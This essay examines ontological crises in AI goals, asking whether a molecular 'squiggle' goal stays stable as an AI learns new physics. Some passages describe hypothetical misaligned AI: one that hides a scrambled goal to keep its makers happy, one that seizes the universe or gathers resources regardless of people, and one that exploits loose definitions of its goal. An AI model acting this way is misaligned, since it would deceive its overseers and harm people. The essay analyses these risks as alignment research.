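Sam Eisenstat is working on condensation, a more general theory of when different models must contain nearly the same set of concepts. *Research directions in condensation* describes cases where concepts don't match one to one. In one example, based on a random walk, a few variables in one model together determine each variable in the other. The neatest results also require well-separated concepts, and the overall shape of a tree may not be well separated from the shape of one branch. Eisenstat also wants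 less artificial examples. *Embedded Agency* had already listed translation between mismatched models as an open problem, and the later results solve only special cases.

### Is the least distortion a matter of taste?

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, doubts that a satisfactory general method exists. Ideally, the new theory would contain the old one as an exact but less detailed version. The agent would then get the same answer whether it ran the new theory and translated the result or translated first and ran the old theory. Taylor says that real changes in physics have not worked this way, so a translation has to distort something. The two corridors can't match exactly either, because crossing the first takes three moves and crossing the second takes four.

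Speed is a simple example from physics. If a ship moving at speed $u$ launches a probe forward at speed $v$, Newton's theory gives the probe a speed of $u + v$. Relativity gives

$$\frac{u+v}{1+uv/c^2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. An agent that wanted its probe to have as much "speed" as possible could keep the old definition, distance divided by time, and accept that speeds no longer add. Or it could keep the rule that speeds add, by switching to a quantity called rapidity, $c\,\text{artanh}(v/c)$, which is no longer distance divided by time.

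The two translations are almost identical for a car. But when a probe accelerates from 99% to 99.9% of the speed of light, its ordinary speed rises by 0.9% and its rapidity by 44%. Both goals are compatible with correct physics, but an agent that values rapidity might use far more fuel to get this increase than one that values ordinary speed.

Someone could measure how much each translation warps the old goal and choose the one that warps it least, as de Blanc in effect does. Taylor objects that choosing the measure looks more like a preference than something rationality could settle. Under de Blanc's measure, the corridor agent goes to the right-hand end, but under a rule that counted steps from the left, it would go to the fourth of the five cells. Taylor also uses the argument against the strong form of the orthogonality thesis. If greater intelligence brings new ontologies, and new ontologies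 warp old goals, then intelligence and goals are not independent.

The computer engineer Wei Dai is more hopeful. His 2012 post *Ontological Crisis in Humans* describes a robot that collects loose change around a house. Its utility function takes a list of everyday objects as input. When a prankster replaces the robot's model of the world with one based on particle physics, the function receives the wrong kind of input and the robot crashes.

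Dai thinks people face a similar problem. In their everyday models, they treat themselves, other people and inanimate matter as basic, and they label a person as being in pain as if pain were a simple property. Physics has no such labels. People get by because they keep the everyday model and use physics only for particular calculations. Dai doubts that this will be enough if people can someday make many copies of their minds or merge them. He hopes that one general procedure for moving between ontologies could solve many ethical problems together, but he also takes seriously that there may be no principled solution.

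One commenter replied that the problem has too many solutions, since a vast number of new goals will do if the robot only has to keep collecting change in its old surroundings. Another suggested that the agent could judge the real world by combining two processes it already has, the one that forms its old model from the world and the one that judges what is in that model. People already do something close to this, but it fails in the cases that worry Dai, where the old way of forming a model no longer gives a sensible result.

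When Taylor later argued that current solutions were unsatisfying, Dai answered that this was very weak evidence that the problem couldn't be solved. Dai is right, but a new algorithm would not by itself answer Taylor's objection that someone still has to prefer one kind of faithfulness to another. A later theory by Kosoy and a colleague illustrates the difficulty. It avoids mismatched ontologies by stating all goals in terms of which computations the universe runs. As a result, no agent in the theory can consider any world worse than nothing at all, which Kosoy recognises is hard to reconcile with human preferences.

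The choice may hardly matter for everyday purposes, because any sensible translation of "go to the right-hand end" or "keep the room at 20 degrees" gives much the same instructions. The translations differ more in extreme cases, such as the probe, and an AI that tries to get as much of something as it can will look for such cases.

### When translation fails

The researcher Stuart Armstrong approved of de Blanc's approach but asked what would happen if such methods failed. His example is an AI that maximizes pleasure over time and then learns that time passes at different rates for different observers. At 99% of the speed of light, ten years for a traveller are about 71 years on Earth. Depending on whose clock the AI used, it might send happy people off at very high speed or forbid them to move. The carbon-ring formula avoids this by specifying a clock that travels with each ring, but only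 someone who already knew about relativity would think to add that.

Armstrong listed five outcomes and rated the danger of each:

| What happens | Armstrong's comment | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| The AI can't make sense of the world | Very unlikely | None |
| The goal is scrambled, and the AI can't affect how well it does | Uncertain how likely | Low |
| The goal is scrambled, but the AI can still pursue it | People may notice the change | Very high |
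| The goal is similar, with a lot of noise | Hard to notice | Maximal |
| The goal is similar, with a little noise | Some safety precautions may survive | High |

Armstrong thought the first outcome very unlikely because the AI's own observations and reasoning would normally have led it to the new theory. The second could happen if the new goal gave wildly different values to states that differed only in chaotic detail, so no plan was better than another. He expected such an AI to do nothing.

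The last two rows come from the complexity of human values. A goal that is nearly right may still lead to disaster, and people get little warning if the AI still seems to want roughly what it wanted before. LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* notes that people might detect a change and repair it safely, or miss it until something went wrong.

A commenter questioned whether such crises would happen at all in an AI whose goal and possible beliefs all used the same fixed ontology. Because the AI could never leave that ontology, it would either grow more and more confused or explain its observations in the old terms, as AIXI-atomic does. Either way, its utility function would still apply unchanged. De Blanc's problem arises only for agents that replace one ontology with another.

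The same commenter thought it extremely unlikely that an AI with almost no influence over its goal would do nothing. It could gather resources to find out whether it had some influence, or act for the sake of unlikely worlds where it had more. Armstrong replied that he meant no influence at all, not very little, and that actions that helped in some unlikely worlds would do harm in others. Someone answered that the AI could never be certain it had none, since even its own hardware might be faulty.

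Another comment described an AI that wants only to move one speck of dust by a micrometre, on a distant planet that probably doesn't exist. That AI would still take over the universe in case the planet exists. The argument works if more resources improve the AI's chances of success, however slightly, but not if every gain in one possible world is matched by an equal loss in another, which is the case Armstrong had in mind.

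An AI with no usable goal might still keep acting. One reader said that anyone who expects it to stop is imagining a confused person falling over. For instance, a part of the AI that managed its memory might have been planning ahead to serve the main goal, and could keep planning without it. The AI would shut down safely only if its designers had built in a way to do so.

The commenters also doubted that a scrambled goal would be easier to notice than a slightly altered one, because an AI of roughly human intelligence would know that it had to keep its makers happy, whatever its new goal was.

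Armstrong's ratings assume that the AI started with something close to human values. A squiggle maximizer starts with a worthless goal, so a little noise would only replace one worthless pattern with another. People would be safer only if the new physics left the AI with no ability or no reason to act, and the commenters gave good reasons not to count on that.

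## Is a molecular pattern a more stable goal than a paperclip?

A molecular pattern is a more stable goal than a paperclip in most respects. Whether something is a paperclip can be a matter of degree, but a carbon nucleus has exactly six protons, and a ring either has 1,000 atoms or doesn't. New physics is also unlikely to overturn what chemists know about carbon at ordinary energies. An AI that wants as many rings as possible would still probe the borderline cases of its definition, and quantum mechanics adds a difficult one. But if its goal did change as it learned more, people would have little reason to expect the new goal to be better.

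### Goals stated in physical terms

In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, the MIT physicist Tegmark (2014) imagines an AI told to maximize the number of people whose souls go to heaven. At first it encourages compassion and churchgoing. Then it reaches a complete scientific understanding of people and finds that they have no souls, so its goal no longer refers to anything. Tegmark thinks the same could happen to any goal that depends on people's current picture of the world, such as making human life as meaningful as possible.

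He argues that the only goals we can now program that are sure to stay well defined are those stated purely in physical quantities, such as energy, entropy or the arrangement of particles. He does not find this comforting, because he thinks humans are a historical accident and not the best solution to any well-defined problem in physics. An AI with such a goal could therefore probably achieve it better by getting rid of them.

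The carbon-ring goal fits his description and avoids one difficulty he raises. A goal about how particles should be arranged at the end of time may be undefined, because time may never end. An arrangement that the AI reached earlier would usually not last. $U_{\text{ring}}$ adds up the lifetimes of rings over all of history, so it needs no final moment, though the total could be infinite if history never ends.

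A goal can be stated in physical terms and still be vague. Tegmark's list of definable quantities includes the fraction of all matter in the form of human beings or *E. coli* bacteria. An AI with that goal would have to decide whether dead bacteria count, and how many mutations turn one species into another. A paperclip has the same problem. A one-gram paperclip contains about $10^{22}$ iron atoms, and nobody can say how many the AI could remove before the object stopped being a paperclip. But a 1,000-atom ring that loses one atom is no longer a 1,000-atom ring. The molecular goal is this precise because atoms are naturally discrete, with a whole number of protons in every nucleus.

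Jessica Taylor, who argues that new ontologies warp old goals, wrote in 2024 that paperclips seem most relevant to minds of roughly human intelligence and become a less natural category for smarter minds.

The concept of carbon should be more stable than the concept of a paperclip. Carbon helps to explain stars, rocks and living things everywhere, while paperclips help to predict only a little of what happens on one planet. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a system with limited capacity to pass information along will tend to represent whatever links different parts of the world most compactly. A superintelligence would therefore probably need to keep a concept of carbon. It wouldn't need a concept of a "ring of exactly 1,000 carbon atoms", but it could easily build one from concepts it did need, and specifying the number 1,000 takes only about ten bits.

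*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), by the pseudonymous lumpenspace, argues that a paperclip maximizer might lose a ruthless contest against an AI that simply sought power. The paperclip maximizer would have to keep translating between its latest physics and a vague human idea of bent wire, which is extra work its rival would avoid.

Translating the goal into a new ontology probably takes little effort. The AI has to consult its definition when it chooses a design, and can then copy the design any number of times. It needs the same physics as a rival does to gather energy or defeat that rival. One commenter also objected to lumpenspace's claim that other writers treat the translation as effortless, since the effort of keeping a goal through changes of ontology is central to the usual argument that alignment is hard.

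Another commenter predicted that readers would accuse lumpenspace of taking paperclips too literally, when they stand for any goal that people don't care about. The squiggle version supports that complaint. A molecule is defined more precisely than a paperclip, so an AI that wanted carbon rings would have less translating to do.

### Physics revises its own vocabulary

There is also a good argument that a paperclip is the more stable goal. Someone who learned physics in 1910 and kept up with it until 1930 had to change their mind about what atoms and electrons were, but not about what paperclips were. People recognise a paperclip by its shape and use, whatever it turns out to consist of. Terms such as "particle" belong to theories, and scientists replace theories. For this reason, the imaginary agent that could believe only in classical atoms failed to recognise visible diamonds, while an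 agent that identified paperclips by their appearance would still have recognised them.

Tegmark partly allowed for this objection when he wrote that a truly well-defined goal would specify how all the particles should be arranged, "quantum effects aside". When quantum effects are included, the arrangement of particles is one of the less secure items on his list.

The best example comes from quantum field theory, in which particles are excitations of fields that fill all of space. An observer moving through empty space at a constant velocity finds no particles, but an observer moving through the same space with a constant acceleration finds a faint warm bath of them. *The Unruh effect and its applications* (Crispino, Higuchi and Matsas, 2007) explains how this effect, called the Unruh effect, arises.

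To count particles, a physicist first sorts the field's possible vibrations into those with positive frequency and those with negative frequency. Frequency is a rate per unit of time, and the accelerating observer measures time differently, so the two observers sort the vibrations differently. Each of the accelerating observer's positive-frequency vibrations, $f_I$, is a mixture of the other observer's positive-frequency vibrations $f_i$ and negative-frequency vibrations $f_i^*$:

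$$f_I = \sum_i \left(\alpha_{Ii} f_i + \beta_{Ii} f_i^*\right)$$

The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ give the proportions. If every $\beta$ is zero, the observers agree about which state of the field is empty. If not, then in the state that looks empty to the first observer, the accelerating one should on average count this many particles in vibration $I$:

$$N_I = \sum_i |\beta_{Ii}|^2$$

Neither observer is mistaken. Crispino and colleagues add that in curved spacetime without any symmetry, no single way of sorting the vibrations is the right one, and there may be no useful concept of a particle. An AI that wanted as many particles as possible would therefore have to decide whose particles counted, and if it counted its own, it could find more by accelerating.

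The effect hardly touches carbon rings, because the bath is extremely cold. For an acceleration $a$, its temperature is

$$T = \frac{\hbar a}{2\pi c k}$$

where $\hbar$ is the reduced Planck constant, $c$ the speed of light and $k$ Boltzmann's constant. An observer who accelerates as fast as a falling stone finds a bath at about $4 \times 10^{-20}$ degrees above absolute zero. The typical energy of a particle in it is about $10^{24}$ times too small to break a bond between two carbon atoms. Even to reach room temperature, the observer would need an acceleration about $7.5 \times 10^{21}$ times that of Earth's gravity.

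The observers also agree on some predictions, even though they count different numbers of particles. *A Manifestly Causal Approach to Quantum Field Theory* (2025) describes calculations for a particle detector accelerating through empty space. Both observers predict that it will click at the same rate by its own clock, but they explain the clicks differently. *There are no particles, there are only fields* (2012) concludes that the field is fundamental because it is the same for both observers.

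An AI could therefore define its goal in terms of fields, or of what suitable instruments would detect. Either definition would work for carbon rings, because the two observers would agree on whether a chemical test had found one. So although the Unruh effect is a strong objection to Tegmark's claim that particle arrangements are guaranteed to stay well defined, it is only a weak reason to doubt that a goal about molecules would be stable.

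### Chemistry outlasts new physics

Physicists rarely need their deepest theory to describe ordinary things. *Cambridge Lectures on The Standard Model* (2024) notes that "we do not need quantum gravity to describe a cup of tea". Physicists instead use an effective theory, which covers a certain range of energies and leaves out whatever makes no noticeable difference in that range.

Carroll (2021), in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*, draws a stronger conclusion. Each effective theory of this kind applies within a specified range of energies and interaction strengths. Once physicists have tested it throughout some range, they can be confident that it will remain accurate there, whatever they discover elsewhere. Carroll argues that they have already tested known physics at all the energies that matter for chemistry, biology and technology. Breaking a carbon-carbon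 bond takes about 3.6 electronvolts, while protons in the Large Hadron Collider collide with a total energy of 13.6 trillion electronvolts. Any deeper theory will therefore have to leave carbon's chemistry almost unchanged.

An AI has a good reason to attach its goal to chemistry instead of waiting for a final theory, which may not exist. *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Reductionism* (2024) describes one view on which physics is a tower of effective theories with no fundamental theory at the bottom. If that is right, an AI that insisted on stating its goal in the most basic terms would never finish, but a goal about molecules would be safe. Such a goal would also be safe if, as another view holds, quantum field theory fails below some minimum length, because the effective theories for larger distances would remain accurate.

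People seem to manage in a similar way. One commenter on lumpenspace's essay pointed out that physics students don't usually change their taste in art or stop having sex after a first course in quantum mechanics. Somebody else replied that losing belief in an all-powerful, perfectly good God can change a person's goals a great deal. These examples are consistent if what matters is whether the new theory still contains what the person cares about. Paintings and lovers still exist under quantum mechanics, but atheism removes God, much as science removed the souls that Tegmark's AI had been trying to send to heaven.

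The students' example is impressive because quantum mechanics is a very large change of ontology, yet the students could learn it and still like the same films. A third participant described quantum mechanics, in its many-worlds interpretation, as replacing a single history with an ever-branching tree of histories, each with its own weight.

According to lumpenspace, the example missed the point because a physics course does not make anyone vastly more intelligent. The first commenter replied that this suggests greater intelligence, rather than the new ontology, would change the students' goals, whereas the essay's argument depends on the ontology. The commenter has the stronger argument here. Still, lumpenspace also says it would count against the essay if increasingly capable AI models kept the exact targets of their training through major changes of ontology, and students can't provide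 that evidence.

Students also differ from a squiggle maximizer because they don't search for the smallest object that qualifies as a painting, so a rough concept of one is enough for them. Carroll's argument makes it likely that an AI's chemistry will keep giving accurate predictions, but it doesn't determine which borderline molecules the AI should count.

### Working at the edge of the definition

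In *Edge instantiation*, Yudkowsky suggests that for most utility functions people might write or teach, the outcome that scores highest is at an extreme of what is possible and looks weird to them. For carbon rings, the extremes that matter are those that would save the AI resources, because it has no reason to make a structure that only arguably counts as a ring if an ordinary ring takes no more resources.

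A strained ring is of this harmless kind. Two carbon atoms with a single bond are normally about 0.154 nanometres apart. As they move apart, the bond weakens gradually, and a standard approximation gives the share of its energy that remains at distance $r$:

$$1 - \left(1 - e^{-20(r - 0.154)}\right)^2$$

When the two atoms are 0.2 nanometres apart, about 64% of the bond's strength is left. This falls to about 27% at 0.25 nanometres and about 10% at 0.3. Chemistry provides no exact distance at which the bond ends, so the AI would have to choose one. But it would make relaxed rings, because stretching a ring takes energy and makes it easier to break, and a loop of 1,000 atoms can close without noticeable strain.

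The choice of distance could also affect how closely the AI can pack the rings. The layers in graphite are about 0.34 nanometres apart. If the AI counted atoms at that distance as bonded, rings of bare carbon packed as closely as those layers would be bonded to one another, and none of them would satisfy the definition. The AI would have to space them further apart, which would be a minor problem because the universe is mostly empty.

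Whether a charged ring counts toward the goal depends on what a carbon atom is. The AI would have something to gain from removing one electron from each ring. This saves only about one part in 22 million of the ring's mass, but charged rings repel each other, which might keep them from colliding and reacting. They count if a carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons. They may not count if it also needs six electrons, but atoms in a molecule share electrons, so even in a neutral ring, assigning exactly six to each atom is partly a convention. The AI would make nearly the same object under either definition.

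Under $U_{\text{ring}}$, a ring that lasts a microsecond adds only a microsecond to the total. A different goal could reward the AI each time it closed a ring. The AI could then keep opening and closing the same bond, and at a million times a second, one set of atoms would earn about $3 \times 10^{13}$ points a year. The ideal universe under this goal would contain molecules that opened and closed forever. The two goals differ only in how they treat time, and an AI trained on tasks that each ended with one finished ring could have learned either.

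Two rings can also interlock like links in a chain, and chemists can make such molecules, called catenanes. No bond joins the two loops, so by the definition of $U_{\text{ring}}$ they are two rings. But they can't be separated without breaking a bond, so an AI whose goal was about separate ring-shaped molecules might count them as one molecule, or as none. Linking rings would be useful to the AI because a sheet of linked rings would hold together without a container. The definition forbids extra bonds only to carbon, so the AI could also build a solid block by joining its rings through oxygen atoms.

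Quantum superposition is the hardest case. A group of 1,000 atoms can be in a state that combines several possibilities, with weights that add up to 1. Physicists have put molecules of about 2,000 atoms, heavier than one of these rings, into a superposition of locations. An AI that learned to count rings before it knew any quantum mechanics would have no rule for counting them in such a state.

The natural rule is to count each possibility in proportion to its weight. A ring in a superposition of 100 places, each with a weight of 0.01, then counts as one ring, and the AI gains nothing by creating the superposition. Physicists use the same weights as probabilities, so this rule fits how an expected-utility maximizer already treats uncertainty.

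Other rules give very different results. If a ring counted fully wherever it had a weight of at least 0.01, the AI could get up to 100 rings from one set of atoms. If any weight were enough, almost every region with enough carbon would always contain rings, and hardly anything the AI did would change the total. An AI that counted branches of history without regard to their weights might try to double its rings by flipping a quantum coin. Forty flips would multiply them by about a trillion, though the number of branches has no exact value because branches have no exact boundaries. All these rules count ordinary rings in ordinary places the same way, and those are the only rings that training is likely to include.

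An AI that was unsure which cases counted could weigh the risk. A design that yields $m$ times as many rings as the ordinary one, but has only a probability $p$ of counting, is worth choosing if

$$pm > 1$$

If chain mail gave 2% more rings but had a 10% chance of not counting, $pm$ would be about 0.92, and the AI would make separate rings. If the AI thought there was a 5% chance that its goal allowed the trick with 100 places, $pm$ would be 5, and it would use the trick. So the AI would avoid doubtful cases that save a little and pursue those that save a lot. This assumes that the question has an answer the AI doesn't know. But as with carbon-13, the AI's history might not settle the matter, and then it would have to adopt a rule with no fact to guide it.

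The same calculation shows that a goal about paperclips would be very unstable. The iron in a one-gram paperclip could make about $10^{19}$ bent chains of 1,000 atoms each. Even if the AI gave such a chain only a one in a billion billion chance of being a paperclip, $pm$ would be about 10, and it would switch to making the chains. Because "paperclip" doesn't specify a size, an AI that wants as many as possible has an enormous incentive to interpret the word broadly. "Ring of 1,000 carbon atoms" does specify the size, so apart from odd rules about superposition, counting borderline cases would save much less material.

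### If the goal changes anyway

The stability of the pattern matters less if the pattern isn't the AI's goal. An AI that makes carbon rings only for the sake of the learned quality $V$ would abandon them for anything with a higher $V$, even if its concept of carbon stayed the same through every change in its understanding of physics. The stability of its goal depends on $V$, which may be much vaguer than "carbon". This kind of squiggle maximizer is also easier to explain as an accident of training than one that values the pattern itself.

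*The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises*, an essay on a personal website, argues that the instability of goals could at least rule out the classic paperclip story. According to the essay, people have no single fixed utility function, and they consider a new idea in many moods and from many points of view, so when their picture of reality changes, some of their values can shift while others survive. If only flexible minds can cope with radical discoveries, an AI with a rigid wish for paperclips could not do the pioneering science it would need to take over the world, so people could notice it and destroy it in time.

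That conclusion is too optimistic, because an AI can make great scientific progress while its goal stays attached to a level of description that the new science does not change. The essay gives protein folding as an example of the pioneering science required, but the AI system AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of proteins without any crisis over its values. An AI whose goal was to make carbon rings could likewise learn a great deal of physics and biology without revising its concept of a ring.

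The essay's author admits that even if the essay is right, it offers people little protection. A dangerous paperclip maximizer would still consume the universe, but only after drifting toward some other goal, perhaps a very alien one. If an AI wanted carbon rings, its new goal would probably be as worthless as the old one, because a better theory of matter would give it no reason to care about people.

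Uncertainty about the goal would not make the AI harmless. Energy and raw materials are useful whichever molecules turn out to count, so a careful AI could collect them first and settle its definition later. It might study physics for a thousand years before making any of the molecules, but it would have no reason to leave the Earth to people during that time.

One commenter on lumpenspace's essay suggested imagining a person who sincerely keeps trying to make diamonds while becoming more intelligent. That person would have to rethink what diamonds are but could still pursue something similar, and could end up doing many very different things with the universe. Taylor similarly expects greater intelligence to change an agent's goals without making all agents want the same thing.

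By contrast, lumpenspace thinks these changes have a direction, because competition favours agents that value intelligence for its own sake. The lasting goal would then be ever more intelligence, not paperclips or human morality. The best reply in the comments is that thinking uses energy, so competition favours only as much intelligence as brings in at least the energy it uses. Once there were no new sources of energy to discover, the winners might be fairly simple machines that spread through space, consumed whatever they found and made more of themselves.
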